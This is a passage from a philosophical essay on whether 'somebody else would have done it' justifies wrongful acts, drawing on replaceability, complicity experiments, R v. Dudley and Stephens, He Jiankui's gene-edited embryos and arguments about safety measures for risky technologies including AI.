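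A company that compares only staying with leaving also overlooks other options. It could tell the other nine that it will stop if they do. It would lose little if they declined, and could save all 100 units if they accepted. Making the offer may therefore make a large difference even if leaving on its own would make none. A consequentialist who takes the reply seriously should look for ways to get the ten companies to agree.

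### The Solzhenitsyn principle

Some people would refuse to take part even if they were certain that taking part made no difference. Glover named their principle after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Someone who holds the Solzhenitsyn principle can judge results just as a consequentialist does, but she also thinks it matters whether she is the one who brings them about. Bernard Williams, whose example of a chemist offered weapons work resembles Glover's, had argued for a morality that allows for this consideration.

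Glover objected that other people may suffer when someone refuses to take part in order to keep her own hands clean. In an example from Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one himself. If he refuses out of concern for his own integrity, nineteen people die whom he could have saved. Glover compared such a refusal to a story in Dostoevsky about a wicked old woman whose one good deed was to give a beggar an onion. Her guardian angel is using the onion to pull her out of the lake of fire when other sinners grab hold of her. She kicks them away because it is her onion, and it breaks.

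He suspected the principle appeals to people partly because they confuse judging an act with judging a person. We can admire a man's horror of killing and still think it led him to the wrong decision.

The objection is strong in the case of the captives, where refusing makes an enormous difference. It is much weaker where someone else really would do the same thing at the same time, because then the refusal leaves nobody else worse off. The director tells the surgeon that the technology will arrive whether or not she helps. If that is true, a consequentialist can't accuse her of keeping her hands clean while others suffer for it. Since her choice doesn't change the outcome, the outcome gives her no more reason to operate than to refuse.

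### Jobs that somebody else would take

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) bases career advice on replaceability. He considers Sophie, a graduate who could work for a charity as a doctor in a poor country on $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 a year in a lucrative job and give away two thirds of it. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turns this one down, somebody else will take it. If she would save ten lives a week and her replacement nine, her taking the job saves one extra life a week. Whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably give away very little, so nearly all of her donations make a difference.

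MacAskill extends this to morally controversial jobs, such as engineering for a petrochemical company. If another engineer would take the job and cause the same emissions, Sophie makes nobody worse off by taking it, and the people who receive her donations are better off. She might even cause lower emissions than her replacement, since she cares about the harm. He cites Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler also deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have.

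The petrochemical case is less clear than MacAskill suggests. He says that a charity with good selection methods will hire the best applicant, so whoever replaced that applicant would do slightly less good. An oil company with good selection methods will also hire the best applicant, and if that is Sophie, the company may well produce more oil with her than without her. She could hold back on purpose, as Schindler did, but then she would have to hide it, like Glover's scientist who works slowly.

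MacAskill asks which career someone has most altruistic reason to choose, and does not claim that anyone is obliged to choose it. He excludes careers he calls reprehensible, such as contract killing and child trafficking, however much someone in them might donate. He also recognises that a replacement may harm different people. A trader who speculates on wheat will make different trades from the person who would otherwise have had her job, so some people are worse off because of her. He thinks the job can still be preferable if she does less harm than her replacement would, or if her donations do much more good than her trades do harm, provided that the harm is an unintended side effect.

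That proviso matters for the director because he can't describe what he does to the forty patients as a side effect of developing the implant. He operates on them without their consent because he needs the results.

MacAskill grants that integrity could be a reason for someone with deep commitments against a job to turn it down, but he thinks many such commitments rest on a mistake about what the job would achieve. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Marx's research, which MacAskill considers an act of great integrity. The practical risks are that the donor may burn out, never get the lucrative job, or pick up her colleagues' values and keep the money.

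### Whether people use the excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they can tell themselves that their choice won't matter. Falk and colleagues offered people in Bonn, mostly students, ten euros each if they agreed to have healthy mice gassed. They first showed everyone a video of how the mice would die. In one condition, 124 people each decided alone about one mouse, and 46.0% took the money. In the other, 128 people decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest of their group chose. If any member took the money, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6% of people took it.

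People who thought the other seven were unlikely to refuse were more likely to take the money themselves. Falk and colleagues asked about these beliefs after people had chosen, so some may have adjusted them to suit their choice. But in a later experiment, uninvolved observers made similar guesses on average, which suggests that self-deception was not the main cause.

Each group was a small version of the ten companies. If 58.6% of people take the money, the chance that seven others all refuse is 0.414⁷, or about 0.2%, so almost anyone who thought "my refusal won't save them" was right, and every mouse in every group died. Among people who thought they had zero chance of making a difference, 17.9% refused anyway, as someone who held the Solzhenitsyn principle would.

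The participants learned only afterwards that laboratories had bred these mice for research, found them unsuitable and would have gassed them all. In a sense, every mouse was going to die anyway. Yet 67 of the people who decided alone each saved a mouse by turning down ten euros.

A second experiment, with 481 people, used a charity donation instead of mice. Participants chose between keeping ten euros and giving fifteen to a charity for children with cancer. Of those who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation of 120 euros, 58.3% kept it, and no group's donation survived. When the groups unexpectedly repeated the choice, the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone. In a further version, people chose one after another and could see the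 earlier choices. Overall, 72.1% kept the money, including almost everyone who chose after somebody had already destroyed the donation.

Nobody in these cases was waiting to step in for a person who refused. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) came closer to testing pure replacement, with experiments on what people do when a competitor might take a profitable deal that they turn down on ethical grounds. According to the 2017 working paper, people were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could otherwise do so, but they did not use this excuse where a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. The 2023 version concludes only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

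Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, describe the evidence so far as mixed. They cite a 2024 study by Ziegler and colleagues in which moral behaviour collapsed completely in an experimental market when the excuse was available, although the participants agreed with a norm against using it. The evidence may be mixed because people can endorse a norm without thinking it very serious. In Bonn, nearly half of the people deciding alone killed a mouse for ten euros, so any norm against doing so must have been fairly weak.

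Danzer and Holzmann surveyed 2,369 people in Germany, offering them choices such as a flight from Munich to Paris or a more expensive train journey with much lower emissions. Some participants read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take the seat. The choices were hypothetical, but for a fifth of participants the researchers carried one out as a cash payment or a donation to a climate charity. In preliminary results, people who read this excuse made more selfish choices, especially about transport and clothing. They also came to believe that more of the other participants were choosing selfishly. This makes it harder to estimate the chance that someone else would act in one's place, because hearing that "someone else will" can itself make that chance seem higher.

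### Geoffrey Hinton's "normal excuse"

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton did some of the basic research behind today's AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because of how people might misuse AI. He had told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

For this to be a justification in Austin's sense, Hinton would have to show that his research was not wrong, which on a consequentialist view depends partly on how much difference he made. The evidence is mixed. Several people independently worked out versions of backpropagation, the method for training neural networks that he helped make famous. But he kept working on neural networks through long periods when most of the field preferred other approaches, and without him the delay that Maas described might have been longer. An engineer who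 joins a large AI company today, when many other qualified people want the job, can claim to be replaceable with much more confidence than Hinton can.

Hinton called it an excuse, though, and excuses usually work by showing that someone didn't know what he was doing or couldn't easily have done otherwise. "Somebody else would have" shows neither, since a person can know exactly what he is doing and be free to stop even if a dozen others could replace him. Andrew Fastow, who helped hide Enron's enormous losses as its chief financial officer, recognized this after serving his prison sentence. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". If his employers had threatened to ruin him, the threat might have excused him a little, whether or not anyone was waiting to take his job.

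Hinton's word "console" is probably more accurate than "excuse". A scientist may reasonably be less unhappy about his work if he thinks the world would be in much the same state without it. He could feel this comfort if he had done nothing wrong, perhaps because nobody could have foreseen the misuse, but so could someone who did wrong, such as Fastow.

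## Whether a certain outcome makes wrongful means permissible

An ambulance driver on her way to a man with a heart attack forces a cyclist off the road, breaking the cyclist's arm. If the man would otherwise have died, the driver may be able to justify this. But suppose she had already heard on the radio that a second crew was treating him. She would have had no justification for hurting the cyclist, because the man's survival was already more certain.

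The laboratory director puts himself in her position when he argues that he should operate on forty people without their consent because pain implants are certain to be developed. That certainty is better evidence that nobody needs him to perform the operations.

### The necessity test

An end can justify a harmful means only if the end would otherwise fail, come later or come in a worse form, because a means that makes none of these differences does harm without advancing the end.

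Suppose pain implants would bring 1,000 units of benefit, and the secret tests would raise the chance of getting them from 40% to 70%. The tests would then be worth 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 units on average, which a consequentialist could weigh against the harm to the forty patients. But if implants are coming whatever the director does, the chance is 100% with or without the tests, so the tests add nothing to it, however valuable implants are.

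If implants are inevitable, harsh means lose their usual justification, which is that the end depends on them. The director can still claim that the tests will bring implants sooner, or that it matters who makes them. He has to argue for each claim separately, because evidence that implants are coming supports neither.

Speed can matter a great deal. If 50,000 people would get an implant in the first year, releasing it twelve months earlier would spare them a combined 50,000 years of pain. But secrecy saves only the time it would have taken the director to find volunteers. If finding forty would take six weeks, secrecy spares patients about 5,800 years of pain, which is still a lot. It spares them none if the factory won't be ready until spring anyway, and the laboratory loses time if regulators reject results from patients who never agreed to take part.

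Passing the necessity test is not enough to justify a harm. *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility* (Pummer 2022) states two conditions that philosophers often use. Its Necessity condition is stricter than the test above, because a harm fails it if some less harmful and otherwise acceptable alternative would achieve the same good. Its Proportionality condition is that the harm must not be too large for the good it achieves. The limit depends partly on whether the harm is a means to the good or a side effect.

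Asking for volunteers would achieve the same good as the secret tests, except for the six weeks saved. The director can therefore weigh only those six weeks against the wrong of testing patients in secret, and he uses the patients as a means to gain that time.

The director might answer that his rival would sell the implant only to armies, so it is important to be first. This race argument may have force, but it can justify only the means he needs to be first. If the rival is a year behind, the director can spend six weeks asking for volunteers and still finish more than ten months ahead.

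### Complaints about the outcome and about treatment

The director can use the inevitability premise to answer some of his critics. A physiotherapist who treats chronic pain may complain that implants will empty her clinic. If the rival would have brought out the same implants at about the same time, the clinic would have emptied anyway, so she has little to hold against this director in particular. Her complaint is about the outcome, whereas a patient who discovers that surgeons put a device into her body without asking has a complaint about how they treated her, which the rival's progress doesn't affect.

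The two kinds of complaint can arise separately. If the project had collapsed a week after the tests and nobody had ever sold an implant, the patient would have the same complaint, but the physiotherapist would have nothing to complain about. If the laboratory had developed the implant with willing volunteers, only the physiotherapist would have a complaint.

An author whose books a company copied without permission to train a chatbot may object both to the copying and to having to compete with chatbots. If chatbots were coming anyway, that weakens only her objection to the competition.

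Inevitability weakens complaints about the outcome, but it does not eliminate even those. The physiotherapist can still complain about the director and his rival together, and about any part of the outcome that was not inevitable.

Even a consequentialist, who thinks the way people are treated matters only for its effects, has to include the effects of the secret tests when comparing outcomes, because the arrival of implants doesn't cause them. The director could weaken the patient's complaint as he weakened the physiotherapist's only by showing that the patient's own loss would have happened anyway.

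### The cabin boy

LegalFly's *R v. Dudley and Stephens (1884)* summarises the case of four English seamen who were adrift in an open boat in July 1884 after their yacht sank. After about twenty days, Captain Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed Richard Parker, the dying cabin boy, and ate his body to survive. The fourth man, Brooks, refused to take part in the killing. A ship rescued the three survivors four days later.

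Dudley and Stephens killed a boy and ate him to survive. The jury found that the men would probably have died without this food, and that the boy was likely to have died before them. They had as strong a case as anyone for defending a killing on the grounds that the victim was going to die anyway, but in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, five judges of the England and Wales High Court held that they were guilty of murder.

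The judges argued, among other things, that the killing might have achieved nothing. If a ship had come the next day, the men would have lived without it, and if no ship had ever come, they would have died anyway. This is true, but a ship might also come when only men who had eaten were still alive, and according to the jury's findings that is probably what happened.

The judges also asked why the men had killed the boy rather than one of themselves. The special verdict, in excerpts published by Michigan State University, states that there was "no greater necessity" for killing him than any of the others. A defender could reply that the boy had the least life left to lose. Edmonds, a philosopher writing on an Oxford blog, adds that he was the only one without a family. But the judges doubted that anyone could compare the value of lives this way, and noted that the men had chosen the youngest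 and weakest.

Their best argument was that the principle would let the person "who is to profit by it" judge whether the killing was necessary. This applies well beyond lifeboats, because the director also has the most to gain from believing that his tests are necessary.

If the boy really was about to die, the men could have waited and then eaten his body without killing anyone. Perhaps they were too weak to wait even a day, but in general, the sooner a victim would die anyway, the less anyone gains by killing him.

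The judges admitted that the men's suffering had been terrible and that the law sets standards judges themselves might fail to meet. They left mercy to the Crown, which commuted the death sentences to six months in prison. In Austin's terms, the men had no justification but a strong excuse. Someone could also think the court was right to reject a general rule permitting such killings, and still wonder whether this one was wrong.

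### When nothing more is lost

In 1961, the Christian ethicist Paul Ramsey proposed that intentionally killing an innocent person is wrong unless that person will die in any case and the killing will save another innocent life. Outka (2002), in *The Ethics of Stem Cell Research*, calls this the "nothing is lost" principle. Ramsey meant it for cases in which one life directly threatens another and nobody can save both, as when a pregnancy will kill both the woman and the fetus.

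Outka extended the principle to embryos left over from fertility treatment. He believed that embryos have a value of their own, so he needed a special reason to let researchers destroy them by taking their stem cells. Clinics in America held perhaps 100,000 frozen embryos at the time, most of which nobody wanted. He argued that if these embryos were never going to develop, nothing more would be lost by using them in research that might help people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease.

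He admitted that this stretched the principle "nearly to the breaking point", because no patient will die tomorrow if a researcher leaves an embryo in the freezer. He refused to stretch it further, to embryos that researchers create in order to destroy them. Those embryos have no future only because the researchers plan to destroy them.

Critics attacked this compromise from both sides. Richard Doerflinger, who defended Catholic teaching, replied that taking cells from a dead body is different from killing something on the grounds that it will die anyway. He also predicted that the limit would not work, since a clinic can easily make a few more embryos than a couple needs and call the extras spares. John Robertson, who thought embryos have only symbolic value, argued that anyone who accepts research on spare embryos should also accept research on embryos made for research, because researchers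 use both as a means.

In *Killing Discarded Embryos and the Nothing-Is-Lost Principle*, Devolder explains that the bioethicist Dan Brock distinguished two meanings of "in any case". If it means "whatever anyone does", the nothing-is-lost principle does not apply to spare embryos, because a clinic could keep them frozen or give them to another couple. If it means "given what other people will in fact do", the principle applies but permits far too much. It would allow a researcher who found an abandoned baby to use it in a lethal experiment because nobody else was going to rescue it. Brock answered that the researcher should look after the baby.

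Devolder proposes a meaning in between, which takes what others will do as fixed but includes whatever the researcher could reasonably do to prevent the loss. She tests it on a version of the story about the visitor and the twenty captives, in which the visitor, Tim, has to shoot one particular captive, Mika, to free the rest. Tim can't save Mika, and she thinks it somewhat plausible that shooting him is permissible. This would be much less plausible if the soldiers held only Mika and, in return for Tim shooting him, offered someone in a nearby village a free restaurant meal. So she adds that the good has to be large enough to justify what she calls the "agency cost", the moral cost of causing the loss oneself instead of letting it happen.

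With these changes, the principle gives someone a provisional permission to cause a loss if three conditions hold:

1. The loss will occur given what other people will in fact do, and the person cannot reasonably prevent it.
2. Causing it can be expected to do some good.
3. The good is in proportion to the agency cost.

The permission is provisional because the research may still be wrong for another reason, such as a lack of consent from the couple whose embryo is used.

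Devolder doubts that the principle can support Outka's distinction. Tim's situation will probably never recur, but researchers use embryos year after year. Each researcher who does so makes other people more comfortable with the practice and gives clinics less reason to develop treatments that leave fewer spare embryos. Since this is true of both kinds of embryo, she concludes that the principle permits research on both or on neither. She grants that if any one researcher abstained, others would have the same influence, so the argument will persuade only someone who already thinks it matters who does the research.

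Most people who defend a technology by its inevitability fail the first condition, because they show at most that the technology is certain, not that the victims' loss is certain. The forty patients were due to have other operations, and nobody except the director was going to put implants into them. Suppose he learns that his rival has bribed the same hospital to run the same tests next week. Others will then cause the loss if he does not, but he could still prevent it by warning the patients.

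Doctors can be wrong about who is about to die. Albert Stevens, one of the eighteen patients in the plutonium experiment, was misdiagnosed with terminal stomach cancer and lived for another twenty years. Researchers who rely on losses that were "coming anyway" also have a reason to want more of them, as Doerflinger feared would happen with the clinics.

### A smaller harm to the same person

The director might say that the forty patients should be grateful, because the rival would have tested the implant on them far more brutally. A principle from the philosopher Frances Kamm seems to support this argument. She thinks people may sometimes do what would normally be wrong "as a substitute for what we may permissibly do and could do", if this is best for the person they harm.

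Pummer illustrates what Kamm calls secondary permissibility with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people think a bystander may turn it onto another track, where it will kill one man as a side effect. Most also think that if there were no other track, it would be wrong to stop the trolley by hurling the man at it, even though this would only paralyse him, because it uses him as a means. But if the bystander can do either, hurling him seems permissible and turning the trolley seems wrong, since either would save the five and the man would be better off paralysed than dead.

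Pummer thinks this is because the man would probably consent to one harm rather than the other. The man might say, "Don't harm me, but if you're going to, hurl me." He would then be giving up his objection to being hurled instead of killed, without agreeing to be hurled.

The principle does not cover the director, because he could not permissibly run the harsher tests himself. The rival would run them, and they would be wrong. In another of Pummer's examples, a murderer is going to kill someone by either freezing or burning him, and the victim says he would rather freeze. The murderer then ought to freeze him rather than burn him, but doing either is still wrong. Similarly, "someone else would have been more brutal" may show that the director ought to test gently rather than brutally, but not that he may test in secret at all.

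### George and the keener chemist

In an example from Bernard Williams's 1973 critique of utilitarianism, a man would make the outcome worse by refusing to take part. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older man tells him that if he refuses, the laboratory will stay open and the post will go to someone with no scruples, who will pursue the research with more zeal.

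Williams thought that a utilitarian would have to find it obvious that George should take the job. Many people, he wrote, would wonder whether that could be the right answer at all. He explained their doubt by saying that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what other people do. Williams considered it an attack on George's integrity for a utilitarian to ask him to count his deepest commitment as one preference among many and set it aside whenever other people's plans make that efficient.

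Glover's reply, that people may suffer so that someone else can keep his hands clean, has some force here, because the keener chemist may produce worse weapons. Peter Railton gave a gentler consequentialist reply. People with firm commitments may do more good over a lifetime than people who constantly recalculate the consequences of their actions. A consequentialist can therefore be glad that George is the kind of person who refuses, though she would still have to say that he made a mistake on this occasion.

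Samuel Scheffler proposed a compromise in which everyone may give their own projects more weight than those projects would have from an impartial point of view. George would then do no wrong whether he refused the job or accepted it.

A commitment does not seem to count just because it is deep. A man's deep commitment to racial purity gives him no reason to turn down a job in a mixed hospital. We respect George's refusal largely because we think he is right about the weapons. This suggests that his reason to refuse comes mostly from what the laboratory does rather than from his integrity.

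The case gives people a good reason to think they may refuse to join a project, even if refusing makes the outcome somewhat worse. It is a weaker argument that nobody may join. If George accepts the job to slow the research down, he is at most permitted to hold it. If his employers then told him to test a gas on prisoners, he would need a separate justification, and the existence of a keener chemist would not provide one. George also has only the older man's word that this chemist exists.

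### Complicity without a difference

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher of law Christopher Kutz discusses people who take part in a wrong without affecting the outcome, such as the Allied airmen who firebombed Dresden in 1945. Thousands took part, and almost any of them could truthfully have said that the city would have burned without him. Kutz argues that each was accountable for what they did together, because each had intentionally done his part.

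A burglary shows why someone might think a person can be involved in a wrong that would have happened without him. Three burglars empty a house while a fourth stands at the corner to watch for the police, who never come. The lookout carries nothing out, and the others would have gone ahead without him. Still, he would be lying if he told the owner he had nothing to do with the burglary.

Kutz's view goes further than Parfit's because it holds the lookout accountable for meaning to take part, even though it is doubtful that he belongs to the smallest group that could have prevented the burglary. It does not follow that he is as much to blame as the others, and a consequentialist will ask what anyone gains by blaming him. But the view explains why a surgeon who operates on the forty patients shares in the wrong even if a colleague was ready to take her place.

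Participation alone cannot establish that a project is wrong. A surgeon who joins a trial with willing volunteers participates just as much, and she does nothing wrong.

### He Jiankui's edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos that his team had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen places. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. A third edited baby was born later. The twins could pass their altered genes on to their children. Greely (2019), a legal scholar, wrote that the experiment violated a strong global consensus against making heritable changes yet.

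He Jiankui did not hide everything from the parents. At a meeting in Shenzhen on 10 June 2017, he told two couples that he had serious things to explain that "might be scary" (Cohen, 2019, *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first gene-edited babies*). But the consent form was 23 pages of very technical language. According to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, the form did not discuss the risk of changing the wrong part of the DNA or mention a common method that fertility clinics use when one partner has HIV. The couples were also offered payments and care worth about $40,000, which *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* suggests may have clouded their judgment.

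He Jiankui claimed that a hospital's ethics committee had approved the study in March 2017. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* reports that the hospital denied having reviewed it and said the signatures were forged. China did not allow assisted reproduction for people with HIV. According to a press roundup by KFF Health News, the authorities said he had also forged blood tests to get around the ban.

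A court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice in December 2019 and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. It gave two colleagues shorter sentences. All three had pleaded guilty. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019) reported that the court said they had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain". According to South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*, the court also found that He Jiankui had forged documents to get past the ethics review and fabricated information so that doctors unknowingly implanted edited embryos. China Daily adds that nobody had verified that the technology was safe or effective, and that the court heard the case in private.

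On Kutz's view, the two colleagues were accomplices if they meant to do their part in the experiment. The doctors who implanted the embryos were not accomplices, because they did not know what they were taking part in, even though they made far more difference to the births than a lookout makes to a burglary.

Several people said something like this was bound to happen. ITIF (2018), an American think tank, quoted an observer who wrote that human germline editing was something "we all knew was inevitable" once CRISPR worked. A commentary on The World (2018) called the births "inevitable and even predictable". A reporter for MIT Technology Review thought the pace of research had made such a birth inevitable, and that if China stopped the work, "it will just happen somewhere else".

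In a December 2018 interview with Hurlbut (2019), an American scholar who studies the politics of biology, He Jiankui said that someone famous in the field had told him not to worry about the ethics, because "in five years, ten years, everything will change". Like other forecasts that a practice will be accepted, this one could be correct without justifying anything he did.

Whether the necessity test supports any of his acts depends on his goal. If he wanted to protect the girls from catching HIV from their father, he did not need to edit them. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* notes that many HIV experts said so at once, since clinics could already prevent father-to-child transmission. If he wanted to give the girls lifelong resistance, ordinary fertility treatment would not have provided it. But people can avoid HIV in other ways, and he exposed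 the girls to unknown risks for a modest extra benefit.

He may have wanted instead to bring gene editing to the world. If the people who called it inevitable were right, someone else would have done so without him, and he could claim only to have done it sooner or better. Neither claim helps him. Hurrying made the outcome worse, because a few more years of work on animals and on embryos that nobody implanted could have made the first births safer. It is also hard to imagine that a more careful scientist would have been worse for the girls. Greely thought the affair had spread distrust and put science at risk, which could also delay useful research.

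He Jiankui probably did need his deceptions (the forged certificate, the false blood tests and the uninformed doctors) to go ahead when he did. An honest ethics committee would have had to turn him down, because Chinese guidelines prohibited implanting an edited embryo. Some couples might also have withdrawn if the consent form had mentioned the ordinary alternative. But he needed these deceptions only because other people might have refused, which they were entitled to do.

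Getting round a refusal is sometimes justified. During the Second World War, people forged papers for refugees because honest applications would have failed. This was justified because the refugees would have died without the papers, and the officials had no right to send them to their deaths. Neither reason applies to He Jiankui. The couples and doctors were entitled to refuse, and if they had, the worst result for his project would have been that somebody else edited an embryo first.

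Another scientist could repeat the experiment with an honest consent form, genuine blood tests and a real ethics committee. That would answer most of the complaints about how people were treated, but the children still could not consent. It would also leave open whether anyone should make heritable changes to human beings at all. In *Human genome editing* (2019), an article in Nature, Hurlbut urged people to ask this question, "whether, not how", and warned that the scientific community's response to the twins should not pre-empt a broader discussion across society.

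He had some reason to worry. Within days of the announcement, the organisers of an international summit on genome editing were writing about a "translational pathway" to germline editing, the steps that would take it from the laboratory to the clinic. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019), in *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing*, objected that an international commission convened by scientific academies was premature, and that letting it set the agenda raised questions about whom it represented. Dickenson, Hasson and Darnovsky (2020), in *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable*, complained that scientists and bioethicists had moved on to drawing a detailed roadmap despite a strong case that the earlier consensus against such editing had been correct.

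An essay from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, argues that the question of whether to do something comes before the question of how to do it, both logically and ethically. People may have to work on both at once, because deciding whether to allow germline editing requires some idea of how safely doctors could do it. But someone who starts by saying that edited children are coming anyway has skipped the question of whether to allow the editing.

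## Whether safety objections lose their point

An engineer at the pain-implant laboratory discovers that the device's battery can overheat and burn the spinal cord. She tells the director that the implant is too dangerous to sell. He answers, as he answered the surgeon, that implants will soon be everywhere whatever the two of them do.

The engineer's report about the battery is a safety objection, which means it objects that a technology, or the way people are developing it, is too dangerous. The director has answered as though she wanted a world without pain implants. If she did, his forecast would matter, because nobody can reasonably ask him to prevent what he can't prevent. But she may only want the laboratory to wait six months for a better battery, or to train surgeons to remove the implant before training any to insert it. She may prefer a weaker current, a year of tests on sheep,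 or a rule that only hospitals with a spinal unit can buy the device. These requests concern timing, the order of steps, design, testing and access, and the director could agree to all of them even if pain implants are sure to become common.

His forecast makes battery safety more important. A fault in one device in a thousand might burn nobody if the implant fails commercially, but it will burn about a thousand people if a million have one. Similarly, nobody could have stopped the spread of the car by 1960, and this was a good reason to demand seat belts.

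An essay on AI from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute defends judging a technology before its effects arrive. It recommends this when progress is fast, a discovery may reach the public quickly, the outcome could be very good or very bad, and people have some means of influencing it. The last condition matters because a warning is useful only if people can act on it. The essay's example is software that learns from past decisions and so learns to discriminate against minorities. It argues that the harm has been smaller than many feared because researchers exposed the problem early and proposed remedies. This is hard to prove, since the fears may have been exaggerated. But the researchers did not have to stop machine learning to change how people used it.

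### The futility objection

Nick Bostrom, who proposed the technological completion conjecture, called the director's kind of answer the futility objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). When an official proposes to cut funding for a risky line of research, scientists often reply that the cut is futile because somebody somewhere will do the work. Bostrom noticed that they hardly ever say this about a proposed increase in their funding, although funding work that will happen anyway seems just as futile. He suspected self-interest, though he allowed that a country may benefit from having the research done at home.

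In his own answer, he conceded much of the forecast but argued that even if people will eventually obtain every important capability, they can influence when and in what order those capabilities arrive. He therefore recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and speeding up those that protect against such dangers.

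Suppose that a machine for building new viruses will arrive in ten years, and a vaccine system that can stop any new virus in fourteen. In each of the four years between, there is a 2% chance that somebody releases a deadly virus. The chance of a release during those four years is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. If governments can delay the machine by one year and bring the vaccines forward by two, both technologies still arrive, but only one dangerous year remains and the risk falls to 2%.

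The best order in which to develop dangerous technologies is not always obvious. Bostrom considered superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, extremely dangerous, but he thought it would be better for it to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He reasoned that superintelligence, if people managed to control it, could help them cope with nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to help them control superintelligence. Someone who disagrees about how much each would help with the other might prefer a different order.

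The principle also requires people to tell protective work from dangerous work, which can be hard when the same result serves both purposes. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably protects its users but also makes the system more useful to someone planning a crime. Some philosophers have gone further and argued that AI safety work may itself increase the danger.

### The climber who is going to fall

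In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine someone watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it won't prevent the fall. She will break a few bones without the chalk but may die if she has it, so giving it to her would be wrong.

They think AI may be in the same position. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Their argument, which they treat as a puzzle because its conclusion is so hard to believe, has four premises:

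1. A failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide safety measures. If the damage that AI can do doubles every year, for example, and safety work postpones the first failure by four years, that failure will be sixteen times as bad. The argument does not apply to safety in general, since a measure such as sterilising a scalpel doesn't help to make the scalpel more dangerous.

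Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three groups. Optimists reject the first premise, because they expect safety to improve until failure is no longer certain. For that reply to work, safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, since a later failure will involve a more powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it will. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, such as regulators, programmers and power switches, which limits their reliability. Near-perfect safety also requires very precise control, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. And if people use AI to protect themselves from AI, the protection will sometimes fall behind for a while, and later lapses will do more harm than earlier ones.

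People who favour mitigation reject the second premise. They would put a net under the climber, so that falling from higher up need not do more harm. The paper replies that nets depend on the same fallible people, and that undoing damage is usually harder than causing it. Mitigation may also make the time of the first failure less predictable. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure certain to come in year five does 25 units of damage. If it is equally likely to come in year two or year eight, the average date is the same but the average damage is (4 + 64) ÷ 2 = 34 units. The paper concedes that some measures that allow a higher climb can also limit a fall, such as handles fixed to the rock, which the climber could grab as she fell.

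A third group, the holists, accept that safety measures make the first failure worse but deny that the first failure matters most. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000.

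This reply is stronger than the paper acknowledges. In the doubling example, suppose the early failure kills 20,000 people and the later one 320,000. The argument compares those two numbers. But unless the early failure persuades people to stop, AI without safety measures will also keep growing for four more years and presumably fail again. The total would then be at least 340,000 deaths, more than the 320,000 with safety measures. The argument therefore works only if a small disaster helps to prevent a large one.

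Cappelen and colleagues answer that it might, because the destruction of the village could lead the town to improve its security. But elsewhere they doubt that people can apply the lessons of an AI disaster fast enough, and by their own reasoning improved security would only postpone the next disaster and make it worse. A small disaster would help most if it led people to give up the climb. They call this hope somewhat naive, though they admit they have no decisive argument against it.

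Even if the hope were realistic, a moral problem would remain. An engineer who knowingly leaves a lethal fault in place so that the victims will serve as a warning uses them as a means. Someone who accepts a moral constraint against this will reject the fourth premise, at least where "making things worse" is measured only by the number of deaths. The paper mentions that some philosophers deny that the premise holds in every case, but considers it a bit desperate to rely mainly on this reply.

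The third premise also assumes that the climber will keep climbing as long as she can. Someone could tell her to stay at four feet until a rope arrives, which would not lead to a higher fall. A rule that no laboratory may train a more powerful system until its current one has passed certain tests is more like that instruction than like giving her chalk. The argument is most convincing against measures that mainly reassure people. As the paper points out, if AI seems safe it will attract more money, which may bring the dangerous systems sooner.

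So the director can't use the argument to dismiss his engineer's objections. Its premise is that the technology is extremely dangerous, and it counts only against making the technology a little safer and carrying on. The paper's list of possible policy consequences includes bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware.

### "Can the Russians do it?"

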